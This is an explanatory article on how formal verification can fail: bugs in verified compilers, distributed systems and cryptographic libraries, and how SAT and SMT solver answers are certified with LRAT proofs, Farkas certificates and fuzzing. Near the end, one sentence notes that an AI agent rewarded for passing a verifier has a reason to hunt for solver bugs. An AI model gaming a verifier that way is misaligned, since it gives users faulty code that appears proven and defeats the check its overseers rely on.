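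| CakeML | HOL4, the language and processor models, and operating-system code | A large compiler proof, and programs have to be in CakeML or translated to it |
| A proved checker inside CompCert | Rocq and CompCert's other trusted parts | A proof of the checker, which may reject correct code |
| SMT-based checking, as for seL4 | The solvers, the comparison tool and the processor model | Hours of computing, limits on optimisation and small changes to the source |

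Translation validation is the most practical choice for a project that already depends on a compiler such as GCC. A verified compiler is more worthwhile when many programs can use it. AI may change which approach is better by reducing the work that proofs require, as the six-week port in *CompCert4Lean* suggests.

*Pleasant Imperative Program Proofs with GallinaC* (2025) combines these methods. It converts a Rocq program into a syntax tree outside Rocq's logic. Before CompCert compiles the tree, Rocq interprets it and confirms that the result matches the original program. This checks the conversion of each program without requiring a proof that the conversion always works.

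### Bugs in verified distributed systems

None of these methods covers hand-written code around the verified part. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several machines. The study found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", which connects verified code to the network and disk, three in the verification tools, and two in specifications. It found none in the distributed protocols in more than eight months of searching.

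Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs could crash or hang a server. Verdi's server treated each read from a network connection as a whole request, so it failed when only part of a request had arrived. It also cleared its old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems and no shim-layer bugs.

One crash occurred in code that Rocq had extracted from a verified function. When a machine rejoined the system, the function built a list of the log entries it had missed, calling itself once for each entry. If the machine was more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls filled the stack, an area of memory with a fixed limit, and the server crashed. The Rocq proof was correct but did not cover memory use. CakeML's theorem would also permit this crash, because it allows a program to stop when memory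 runs out.

The specification bugs would have let faulty code pass verification, although they did not cause any wrong results. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to remove its protection against carrying out the same request twice, and the altered system still passed.

### Two versions of a Lean string function

Proofs and running programs can also use different definitions of the same function. In Lean's logic, a string is a sequence of characters. According to the Lean Language Reference, compiled code stores it as an array of bytes along with its length, which makes many operations faster. The compiled string functions have to agree with the logical ones, but Lean doesn't require a proof that they do.

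In September 2026, Trail of Bits reported the mismatch in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, the function behind its bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its researchers found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code review method. Every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the mismatch.

`#print axioms` exposes the bogus theorem, but users of a compiled program get no such warning. A developer could prove, using only the three standard axioms, that a program returns empty text for a request far past the end of a document, and the compiled program could still return the entire document. A post on kirancodes.me describes a separate fault, a heap overflow in the runtime that all compiled Lean programs use.

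### Defects in verified cryptographic libraries

Cryptographic code is a popular target for verification because it is short and a small mistake can expose secrets. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of experience with HACL\*, a library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers verified 245,000 lines in the language F\*, from which tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The library also has 1,800 lines of unverified C. The developers found mistakes in their specifications twice. Users found bugs in the unverified part more often, including code that put bytes in the wrong order on an unusual processor.

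Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also develops libcrux, a partly verified library in Rust. According to GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), an unverified fallback for certain Arm processors passed the wrong arguments to an operation, which produced incorrect hashes, shared secrets and signatures. The code that called the operation was verified, but its proof assumed that the operation worked.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Four were in verified specifications and proofs, and nine were in unverified code. In one of the nine, a counter could wrap around to zero and repeat a number that has to be unique for each message, which can let an attacker read or forge messages.

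One of these four concerned ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. A step called decompression multiplies a number y by 3329/2ᵈ and rounds the result. To round to the nearest whole number, a program can add half the divisor before dividing:

(3329 · y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, rounded down.

The specification added 1664 where it should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹. With y = 0 and d = 1, it gives 1664/2 = 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) traces the number to the compression function just above it, where 1664 is correct.

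The Rust code used the right formula, so users got correct results. A finished proof would have exposed the disagreement, but there was no such proof because the build accepted the relevant module without checking it. The build also skipped "slow" modules by default, including one with a false lemma stating that every 12-bit value fits in a single bit. But the project's documentation listed both modules as fully verified.

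Bhargavan had written that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. For the two ML-KEM specification errors, that claim is defensible because the Rust code was correct. Calling that code verified is harder to defend, since no proof connected it to the specification. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, has since released a competitor to hpke-rs, but readers can check these errors against the public code. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and reports that the two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

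Proofs that cover the code can expose bugs that ordinary tests miss. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a hash function that can produce its output over several calls. If a call began partway through an eight-byte block, the Rust code wrote the next blocks from the start of the output and overwrote bytes it had just produced. A single call always gave the right answer. The proof failed for calls that began partway through a block, and an AI agent drafted a bug report with a one-line fix.

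Many libraries contain separate versions of the same algorithm for different processors. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an AI system wrote the proofs for a production library in 11.4 hours for $466.99. The proofs cover the portable version but not the faster ones that use special processor instructions, so a user needs to know which version a machine will run.

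Even a proof about the final binary covers only the uses it describes. *Pre-QED* (2026) gives the example of a small library that reads data from a buffer. A test program opens the buffer, reads up to 64 bytes and closes it. An automated system proved that the compiled test program never crashes, for any input up to 64 megabytes. But the library compares the length of each read with the size of the whole buffer, not with the part that remains. If a program reads 64 bytes from a 100-byte buffer and then tries to read 64 more, the second read runs past the end. The proof does not cover this case because the test program reads only once.

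## How can a SAT solver's "no solution" be checked?

The proof about seL4's binary and Alive2's checks of LLVM both depend on an SMT solver's result that no counterexample exists. SMT solvers can reason about arithmetic and other theories, and they usually contain a SAT solver. A SAT solver decides whether a formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false.

If the solver answers "satisfiable", it also prints an assignment, which anyone can check by putting the values into the formula. The answer "unsatisfiable" comes with nothing to check, and a formula with 300 variables has about 10⁹⁰ possible assignments, far too many to try. If the solver wrongly skips part of the search, it can print "unsatisfiable" just as it would after a complete search.

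In many applications, "unsatisfiable" is the reassuring answer. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) lists security analyses that search for a program whose running time reveals a secret, a leak through a processor's speculative execution, or an attack on a communication protocol. An engineer can expose a false report of an attack by trying the attack, but nobody has a reason to look further when the solver wrongly reports that none exists.

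### Refuting four clauses in two steps

SAT solvers read a formula as a list of clauses, all of which have to be true. A clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. Here is a small unsatisfiable formula:

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

Each clause rules out one of the four possible assignments, so none is left. Larger formulas need a method that doesn't list the assignments.

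The basic operation is unit propagation. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining literal has to be true. Setting it to true may force a literal in another clause in the same way. Propagation stops when nothing more follows or when every literal in some clause is false, which is a conflict.

Reverse unit propagation (RUP) uses this operation to test whether a new clause follows from the existing ones. The checker assumes that every literal in the new clause is false, and then propagates. A conflict shows that the assumption was impossible, so the new clause must hold. Two such steps refute the example:

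- **Step 5 adds the clause x.** The checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes both literals in clause 2 false.
- **Step 6 adds the empty clause**, which has no literals and so can never be true. There is nothing to assume. Clause 5 forces x to be true, clause 3 forces y to be true, and both literals in clause 4 are then false.

The proof needs step 5 because none of the original clauses has just one literal, so propagation could not start without it.

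In a formula with millions of clauses, most of the checker's work is finding the clauses that propagate. Hints remove this search. In the LRAT format, with x written as 1, y as 2 and "not" as a minus sign, the proof is:

`5 1 0 1 2 0`
`6 0 5 3 4 0`

Each line lists the number of the new clause, its literals up to the first 0, and then the hints, which are the numbers of the clauses to use, in order. For step 5 the checker looks up clauses 1 and 2 and ignores the rest. If the hints were 1 and 3, clause 1 would force y to be true, which would make clause 3 true, and the checker would reject the step because it found no conflict. A bad hint can therefore make the checker reject a valid proof, but it can't make it accept an invalid one.

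### From DRUP to LRAT

An older kind of proof recorded every use of resolution, the rule that, for example, combines x ∨ y and x ∨ ¬y into x. Resolution proofs are easy to check, but SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* explains that solver developers lost interest in them because they were complicated to produce and took too much space. In the formats that replaced them, a solver lists the clauses it learns during its search.

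| Format | What the proof contains | What the checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| RUP | Each clause the solver learned | Search all the clauses so far for a conflict |
| DRUP (popular in 2013) | Also, when the solver discarded a clause | Search only the clauses still in use |
| DRAT (2014) | Also, steps that preserve satisfiability without following logically | Search, with extra tests for the new kind of step |
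| LRAT (2016) | Also, clause numbers and hints | Look up the clauses named in the hints |

DRAT made proofs easier for solvers to write but left the checker with more searching to do. LRAT removed that search by adding hints to the proof. In *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues used an untrusted program, drat-trim, to read a DRAT proof and add the hints. The program could even turn an incorrect proof into a correct one without harm, because the final checker tests only the result. The solver CaDiCaL can now write LRAT directly.

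Solvers save time by exploiting symmetry, so DRAT allows steps that do not follow logically. Suppose a puzzle asks for a way to colour some numbers red or blue, and the colours are interchangeable. "Number 1 is red" does not follow from the rules, since swapping the colours in any solution gives another solution. But if the puzzle has a solution, it has one in which 1 is red. Adding the clause "1 is red" therefore can't make a solvable puzzle unsolvable, and it halves the search.

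DRAT's general rule is resolution asymmetric tautology (RAT). Let C be the new clause and l one of its literals. For every existing clause D that contains ¬l, the checker removes ¬l from D, joins the rest to C, and tests the combined clause by RUP. If every combined clause passes, C may be added.

To see why this is safe, take any assignment that satisfies the existing clauses. If it also satisfies C, nothing needs to change. If not, set l to true, which makes C true. Only clauses containing ¬l could become false. For each such clause D, the combined clause was true before the change and C was false, so some literal in D other than ¬l was true. That literal is still true, so D is too.

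Deleting a clause is also safe, because it only removes a restriction. So if the original formula had a solution, every later list of clauses would have one too, and none could contain the empty clause.

### Fuzzing and competition rules

SAT solvers are heavily optimised programs, and they sometimes give wrong answers. *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers* (Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere, 2010) describes fuzzing, which runs solvers on large numbers of generated formulas. Fuzzing exposed crashes, "solutions" that did not satisfy the formula, and wrong verdicts. A second tool shrank each formula that triggered a failure to help developers find the cause. More recently, Philipp reported wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from the solver clasp and a soundness defect in the proof checker drat-trim.

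Fuzzing improves a solver but says little about its answer to one particular formula. For that, users need a proof.

The annual SAT Competition helped make proofs standard. It has required them in its tracks for unsatisfiable formulas since 2013, and SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014) made DRAT the only accepted format. The main track now requires proofs, and one incorrect proof disqualifies a solver under SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*.

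*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that solvers had 5,000 seconds for each formula and checking tools had 45,000. If the checker ran out of time, the formula counted as unsolved. The organisers reported that checking now takes roughly as long as solving, and much less time with LRAT. *Introducing certificates to the hardware model checking competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the competition for hardware model checkers, which search chip designs for errors, has also made certificates compulsory.

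The SAT Competition's parallel track does not require proofs. When many solvers share learned clauses, a step in one solver's proof can depend on a clause from another. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) announced the first verified checker that follows such a group of solvers while they run. The checker adds less than 20% to the running time of a similar setup with unverified checking.

### Proofs of 200 terabytes and more

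Some mathematical questions reduce to one very large formula. In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, three numbers with a² + b² = c². *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is impossible, because such a division exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

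The computation took 800 processor cores about two days and produced a DRAT proof of almost 200 terabytes. The previous record, from 2014, was 13 gigabytes, according to CNRS News. The method, cube-and-conquer, splits the problem into cases called cubes, each fixing the values of some variables. The solver refutes each case separately, and a further proof shows that the cases cover every possibility.

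*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) repeated the work with a checker extracted from Rocq. Re-solving a million cases took 508 processor-days, adding hints took 871, and checking took 2,608. The proof with hints took up 389 terabytes.

*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) settled a century-old question about colouring the numbers from 1 to n so that a, b and c never all have the same colour when a + b = c. With two colours, this is possible only up to n = 4. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. Heule proved that with five colours the limit is 160.

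The compressed LRAT proof takes up 2.18 petabytes, and no larger SAT proof seems to have appeared since. Solving took 14 processor-years, adding the hints took 20.5 and checking took 15.6. The five colours are interchangeable, so each colouring has 120 versions. Heule added clauses that fix the order of the colours and justified them with a separate DRAT proof, which adds almost a million clauses but takes up only 35 megabytes.

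Few people can store such files. For the Pythagorean triples, Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte archive from which others could regenerate the proof. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, found in August that the link no longer worked. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) describes checking each proof, publishing its hash and then deleting the proof. A sceptic still has to repeat the computation, but can use the hash to confirm that it produced the same file.

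A checker can also read the proof while the solver writes it. *Happy Ending* (2024) used this method to show that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. CaDiCaL sent its LRAT output straight to a verified checker, so nobody had to store the proof.

Szeider later solved the problem again and streamed 174 terabytes of proofs, for 312,418 cases, into Lean. Every check succeeded, but Szeider does not claim to have proved the theorem. The tool ran Lean's verified checker through `native_decide`, which adds an axiom for each compiled calculation. An early version of the tool used the same name for the incoming data in every run, so each axiom stated that the same data refuted a different case. These axioms contradict one another, so they could be used to prove anything. The current version gives each stream its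 own name, but using it for the hexagon problem would mean solving all the cases again.

### Verified checkers and what they leave to trust

Hints make an LRAT checker simple enough to prove correct, and several groups have done so. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built one in Rocq and another in ACL2, a proof assistant common in the hardware industry. Heule used an ACL2 checker for Schur number five. Szeider compared more recent ones on the same machine:

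| Checker | Proved correct in | 276 MB proof | 58.7 GB proof | Software whose correctness the proof does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lrat_isa | Isabelle | 0.8 seconds | Not tested | LLVM's translation to machine code |
| cake_lpr | HOL4 | 12.7 seconds | 43 minutes | None of the checker's compiled CakeML code |
| Lean's checker, with Szeider's tool | Lean | 20.9 seconds | 54 minutes | Lean's compiler and runtime |
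| lrat-check | Not verified | 2.8 seconds | 11 minutes | The whole checker |

The solver needed 294 minutes to produce the larger proof, so verified checking is practical even at this size. The fastest checker, lrat_isa, accepts only RUP steps and read a more compact version of the smaller proof. Philipp reports that a verified checker written by AI agents matches the fastest unverified one. By contrast, a Mathlib command that makes Lean's kernel replay every step ran out of memory on a proof of only 63 megabytes.

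All these checkers need a parser to read the formula from a file. If a parser drops a minus sign, the checker may correctly refute the wrong formula. Heule guarded against this by having the ACL2 checker print the formula it had read and comparing the printout with the original file.

The encoding, which turns the original problem into clauses, is harder to check. For Schur numbers, a variable stands for "number j has colour i". Some clauses require every number to have a colour, and others forbid a, b and c from all having colour i when a + b = c. If a programmer leaves out a clause, the formula allows extra colourings, so if it is still unsatisfiable, the original problem has no solution either. But a clause that is too strict can rule out a genuine solution and make "unsatisfiable" the wrong answer. Heule did not verify the encoding, on the grounds that it takes only a dozen lines of C.

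*Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) describes proofs with "trusted additions", clauses that the solver adds during its search and the checker accepts without proof. They exclude solutions the solver has already found so that it can look for others. A mistake in the code that writes these clauses could also exclude a solution the solver has not yet found.

A proof assistant can check the step from a formal statement to the clauses given to a SAT solver. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) states that nobody can formally guarantee that an encoding expresses the conjecture correctly, but this is true only of the earlier step, from an informal question to a formal statement. Szeider wrote encodings in Lean for five problems and proved that if the clauses are unsatisfiable, the mathematical statement is true, so readers have to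 check only the Lean statement. One of the encodings was used to confirm that 18 is the smallest number of people among whom there must be four mutual acquaintances or four mutual strangers.

These theorems would fail the usual test that a Lean proof depends only on the three standard axioms. The largest depends on 914,425 additional axioms, all from `native_decide`. These all rely on the same compiler and runtime, so their number matters less than it seems to.

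Researchers can test an encoding even without a proof that it is correct. *A 112-Vertex Counterexample to the Petersen Coloring Conjecture* (2026), a result found with extensive help from OpenAI's models, depends on showing that a certain graph has no colouring of a particular kind. The solver found that two separately designed encodings of the problem had no solution. For a graph known to have such a colouring, the same encoding programs produced formulas that the solver could satisfy.

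When the checker, drat-trim, rejects a proof, it can print "s NOT VERIFIED" and still exit with the code for success. A script that relied on the exit code or searched the output for "VERIFIED" would then accept the rejected proof, so the project's script requires the whole line to be "s VERIFIED".

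## Why are SMT solvers harder to check?

A SAT solver's proof needs only a few kinds of step, all about clauses. An SMT solver also reasons about numbers, functions, arrays and statements that begin "for every", and each kind of reasoning needs its own kind of evidence. Many solvers can't produce all of this evidence, and users rarely check the evidence that solvers do produce.

### How the parts of a solver fit together

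*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. A function goes through a list `a` of integers and keeps a bound, `ub`, which it raises whenever it meets a larger number. The programmer supplies the invariant that, before the function looks at element `i`, `ub` is at least `a[j]` for every `j` below `i`.

Verus has to show that one more pass through the loop preserves the invariant. It asks the solver for a case where the invariant holds before the pass and fails afterwards, when the new bound, new, is the larger of ub and a[i]. The solver can rule this out in five steps:

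1. If the invariant fails, some position below i + 1 holds a number greater than new. The solver names this position k.
2. Either k < i or k ≥ i. The SAT engine splits the search into these two cases.
3. If k < i, the old invariant applies to k, so a[k] ≤ ub ≤ new. This contradicts step 1. Applying a "for every" statement to a particular value is called quantifier instantiation.
4. If k ≥ i, then i ≤ k < i + 1. Since k is a whole number, k = i.
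5. Equal positions hold equal elements, so a[k] = a[i] ≤ new. This also contradicts step 1.

The SAT engine treats each basic statement, such as k < i, as a variable and assigns it true or false. Theory solvers then test these values against the rules of arithmetic or equality. If the values break those rules, the theory solvers return a clause that excludes them, such as "k < i and k = i are not both true", and the SAT engine tries again.

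The full query for this loop is about 6,000 lines long, because Verus adds axioms about vectors and other standard types. Each "for every" axiom has infinitely many instances, so the solver also has to choose which ones to try.

Most solvers also rewrite formulas into simpler ones, and a rewriting rule has to hold in every case. For example, replacing x / x with 1 is wrong when x = 0, because the standard language for SMT solvers allows division by zero to have any value.

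The table shows what a checker needs for each kind of step.

| Kind of step | Use in the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SAT reasoning | Splits the search and closes both cases | The clauses used, as in LRAT |
| Naming | Calls the bad position k | A name that appears nowhere else |
| Quantifier instantiation | Applies the invariant to k | The value that replaces j |
| Arithmetic | Concludes that k = i | Multipliers for the inequalities, and any rounding |
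| Equality | Concludes that a[k] = a[i] | The chain of equalities |
| Rewriting | None | A rule that the checker can confirm |

### When "unsatisfiable" means "verified"

Dafny, F\* and Verus let programmers write specifications alongside their code. For each claim about the code, these verifiers query a solver, usually Microsoft's Z3, for a counterexample. They accept the code if the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for every query. No small kernel checks the solver's reasoning, so the solver is part of the trusted computing base. Philipp notes that the trusted computing base of EverCrypt, a cryptographic library verified in F\*, includes Z3.

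Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, the other main solver for program verification. Z3 is about 65 times as long as Lean's kernel.

The dangerous mistake is again a wrong "unsatisfiable", which makes the verifier accept faulty code.

### Fuzzing with a known answer

To catch wrong verdicts by fuzzing, a tester has to know the right ones. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, solved this problem by joining two formulas so that the answer for the result is certain. Take these two:

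- x > 0 and x > 1
- y < 0 and y < 1

Both are satisfiable, for example with x = 2 and y = −1. Now introduce a new variable z, intended to equal x + y. Then x equals z − y, and y equals z − x. Replace one x in the first formula and one y in the second accordingly, and join the results:

x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1

With x = 2, y = −1 and z = 1, the four parts become 2 > 0, 2 > 1, −1 < 0 and −1 < 1, which are all true. The same argument works for any two satisfiable formulas. If we take a solution of each and set z to x + y, every replacement has the same value as the variable it replaced. If a solver answers "unsatisfiable", it has a bug, and no second solver is needed to prove it.

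In one test, the original formulas amounted to x = −1 and y = −1, and the tool joined them using z = x · y. CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, answered "unsatisfiable", although z = 1 gives a solution. The developers had introduced the bug in a recent change and quickly fixed it.

The replacements are essential. When the team joined the original formulas without them, only 5 of 50 bugs reappeared.

A similar method joins two unsatisfiable formulas with "or" and adds the equation z = x + y to the result. Without this equation, z could take a value unrelated to x and y, and the new formula might have a solution.

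Semantic fusion can catch mistakes that two solvers share. Z3 and CVC4 both returned "satisfiable" for one unsatisfiable formula about strings, so comparing their results would not have exposed the error.

Other fuzzers compare solvers' answers, which lets them change formulas more freely. *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers* (Winterer, 2024) describes operator mutation, which replaces an operator with another of the same type, such as < with ≥. Nobody knows in advance whether the new formula is satisfiable, so the fuzzer runs two solvers on it and checks whether their answers differ. This simple method found 1,254 bugs in Z3 and CVC4, including 312 soundness bugs. A later version, which also inserts new expressions, found another 322.

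Language models can extend fuzzing to parts of a solver that older fuzzers don't reach. When a model writes test formulas directly, about half are invalid. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) instead has GPT-4 read the documentation for each theory and write a program that generates expressions for it. The fuzzer puts these expressions into formulas that previously triggered bugs. About ten million tests produced 727 failures, which were reduced to 45 bug reports. Eleven of the bugs involved new or solver-specific theories that earlier fuzzers could not test.

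*CAST Continuous Fuzzing for SMT Solvers* (2026) describes a service that fuzzes cvc5 and Z3 as their developers change the code. The service uses mutation and comparison and found 42 bugs in 90 days.

### What the bug counts show

| Campaign | Bugs | Soundness bugs | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winterer and colleagues, four months in 2019 | 45 confirmed | 29 | 12 |
| Winterer, July 2019 to July 2024 | 1,825 | 483 | No separate figure |
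| Sun and colleagues | 45 reported | 4 | 35 |
| *CAST Continuous Fuzzing for SMT Solvers* | 42 | 12 | No separate figure |

Winterer's five-year total includes the 2019 results. Of its 483 soundness bugs, 395 were in Z3 and 88 in CVC4 or cvc5, and 286 affected the solvers' default modes. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Christakis and colleagues, 2020) reports 29 critical bugs across seven solvers, so the problem extends beyond Z3 and the CVC solvers.

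Fuzzing researchers count any wrong verdict as a soundness bug, including a wrong "satisfiable". Most of the examples that Winterer and colleagues describe in detail are wrong "satisfiable" verdicts, which would not make a verifier accept faulty code.

The totals also don't measure how likely a particular answer is to be wrong. The 2019 tests used about 800 million deliberately strange formulas, and most of the Z3 bugs involved strings or products of unknown real numbers. Typical queries from a program verifier look quite different. In November 2026, Philipp reported that Z3 wrongly returned "unsatisfiable" for a small problem about finite sets, in which B must be a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3} and contain 0, and B ∪ B must have four members. B = {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution. But Verus never sends Z3 queries about this kind of finite set.

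A solver may still have bugs when fuzzing stops finding new ones. In Sun and colleagues' 24-hour comparison, the fuzzers mostly ran less than half of each solver's code. Most of the bugs they reported existed only in development versions, but three in Z3 had existed for more than six years. Winterer's tests on large numbers of small formulas suggest that recent releases are more correct than older ones, so bug fixes seem to have helped.

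### A wrong answer about zero-knowledge programs

In early 2026, the developers of NAVe, a verifier for zero-knowledge programs, found a case where the SMT solver cvc5 wrongly returned "unsatisfiable". A zero-knowledge program lets people prove they ran a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. Some blockchains use such programs to protect large sums of money. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* explains what went wrong.

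A compiler turns a zero-knowledge program into equations over a finite field. The field here is the whole numbers below a huge prime, with arithmetic that wraps round at the prime. The equations often split a number into bits. Two bits b₀ and b₁ represent b₀ + 2b₁, which is at most 3, so b₀ + 2b₁ = 4 has no solution. In general, n bits can't represent 2ⁿ or more, and cvc5 used this fact as a shortcut.

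The shortcut is valid only if every variable in the sum is 0 or 1, and cvc5 applied it before checking this. The developers reduced the problem to one equation:

2w₀ + w₁ = 4

Here w₀ and w₁ can be any numbers in the field, so w₀ = 2 and w₁ = 0 is a solution. But cvc5 detected a sum of two terms equal to 2², treated the terms as bits, and returned "unsatisfiable".

NAVe looks for security faults by using cvc5 to search for values that satisfy a program's equations but violate the property it should have. A single equation like the one above could make cvc5 wrongly rule out all such values, and NAVe would then report a faulty program as safe. The open-source version of Picus, another verifier for zero-knowledge programs, uses the same part of cvc5. An attacker who found a fault in a program approved this way might steal money or private data. TBTL does not report any real program that either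 tool wrongly approved.

The fix moved six lines so that the check for bits came first. The cvc5 developers merged it on 27 February 2026. Sun and colleagues had earlier found another bug in cvc5's finite-field theory, which made the solver return wrong values for a satisfiable formula.

### Certificates for arithmetic

A correct checker would have rejected any certificate for cvc5's wrong answer, because nothing showed that w₀ and w₁ were bits. For ordinary inequalities, the evidence can be very short. Suppose a solver reports that these three can't all be true:

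- A: 2x + y ≤ 4
- B: x + 2y ≤ 4
- C: x + y ≥ 3

The certificate is three multipliers: 1 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. Adding A and B gives 3x + 3y ≤ 8, and multiplying C by 3 gives 3x + 3y ≥ 9. These two inequalities contradict each other, so A, B and C cannot all be true.

The checker confirms that none of the multipliers is negative, does the multiplication and addition, and checks that the variables cancel and leave a false statement. None of this depends on how the solver found the multipliers. If the solver supplied 1, 1 and 2, the sum would be x + y ≤ 2, which is not a contradiction, so the checker would reject the step.

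This is a Farkas certificate. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist for every finite set of linear inequalities with no real solution.

Certificates for whole-number inequalities need additional steps. The inequalities x > 0 and x < 1 have the solution x = ½, so no multipliers can refute them. If x is a whole number, the certificate can first round them to x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0, and a multiplier of 1 for each then gives a contradiction. Verus's loop example needs the same kind of rounding to get from k < i + 1 to k ≤ i.

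Once the checker accepts the multipliers, it can add the clause "not A, or not B, or not C". The SAT part of the proof uses this clause like any other. An SMT certificate can therefore be a clause proof in which some clauses come with evidence from a theory.

Some rules that are safe in SAT proofs are unsafe in SMT proofs. Suppose the only clause is "x < 3". DRAT's RAT rule allows adding "x > 5", because no clause contains its negation. That would be harmless if the two statements were unrelated variables, but x can't be both less than 3 and greater than 5, so a satisfiable formula becomes unsatisfiable. Philipp's certificate format for Z3 excludes RAT steps for this reason.

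### Proof formats and checkers

Alethe is a proof format that several solvers and checkers share. As *PICID* (2025) explains, an Alethe proof lists assumptions taken from the query, followed by steps that each name a rule and the earlier results it uses. The last step derives the empty clause. The usual checker, Carcara, is written in Rust and is much smaller than a solver, but it has no proof of correctness, and Philipp notes that it skips some steps.

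Solvers often leave out details, for example by silently reversing an equality. Carcara can fill in some of these gaps, a process called elaboration. *Alethe* (2021), a proposal by the format's developers, warned that in the worst case, filling in a step can be as hard as solving an SMT problem. It suggested calling a solver that could produce a detailed proof of the missing step in such cases.

cvc5 also has its own format, the cooperating proof calculus, which covers more theories than Alethe. Two programs check it: Ethos, written in C++, and Logos, written in Lean. Z3's built-in proofs use another format. According to Shah and colleagues, these proofs are coarse and don't cover all of Z3's features.

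A proof assistant can remove the need to trust a separate checker by reconstructing the proof. It translates each step into inferences that its own kernel accepts, and the result is an ordinary theorem. Isabelle can do this for Alethe proofs, and Rocq can do it for a subset of Alethe's rules. The lean-smt tool replays cvc5 proofs in Lean, and SMTCoq runs a verified checker inside Rocq. If one of these tools doesn't support a rule or theory that the proof uses, the reconstruction fails and the user has no theorem, even if the solver was right.

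### Coverage and cost

A solver that has to produce a proof may not finish in time, because it must record its reasoning and may have to turn off some optimisations. Shah and colleagues measured this effect on queries from program verifiers, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. They also tested their own solver, Sundance, which always produces proofs.

| Source of queries | Z3 without proofs | Z3 with proofs | cvc5 with proofs | Sundance |
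|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verus | 99.8% | 97.7% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Dafny | 98.0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 73.7% |
| F\* | 97.8% | 97.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |

Z3 has an advantage because every query came from a project that programmers had already verified with Z3. It is fairer to compare Z3 with and without proofs. When Z3 has to produce proofs, it solves slightly fewer of the Verus and F\* queries, but it loses nearly a third of the Dafny queries. The team also left out queries that use theories Sundance doesn't support, which made up between 3% and 9% of each set.

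The SMT solver Sundance has 13,612 lines of code and leaves out most preprocessing. All its parts communicate through clauses, so recording a proof adds little work. Its checker accepted every proof except one, on which it ran out of time. The checker can use other SMT solvers to confirm the theory clauses, but the user must then trust a solver for those clauses. Each clause is a much smaller problem than the original query.

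A proof can also contain steps with no evidence at all. Philipp's extended version of Z3 marks such a step as a "hole", and the checker always rejects it. The checker then traces back from the final contradiction to find the steps that the contradiction depends on. Holes elsewhere don't affect certification, but a single hole among these steps leaves the answer uncertified, so an unsupported rule can't hide a gap in the proof.

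### Choosing between fuzzing and certificates

Fuzzing needs no proof format and no help from the solver's developers. Fixing the bugs it finds benefits every user of the solver, including those who never check a proof. But as with SAT solvers, only a certificate lets a user check that a particular answer is correct.

*LLM2SMT* (2026) describes building a solver with no human-written code. A user could rely on a certified "unsatisfiable" result from such a solver without reading its code.

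Certificates matter more when an AI system writes the code being verified because, as Philipp points out, an agent rewarded for passing the verifier has a reason to look for solver bugs.

A certificate also has to refute the right problem. A query file can add an assumption and later withdraw it. Philipp found that Sundance ignored the withdrawal. For a file whose only contradiction came from a withdrawn assumption, it returned "unsatisfiable" and produced a valid proof, which a verified checker accepted. Sundance's developers plan to fix this. A checker can guard against such mistakes by reading the original query instead of relying on the solver's version of it.

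## Can AI agents write verified software that nobody reads?

AI agents can now prove many small programs correct with little human help. A proof's value depends on the specification, which agents increasingly write too.

### How much can models prove?

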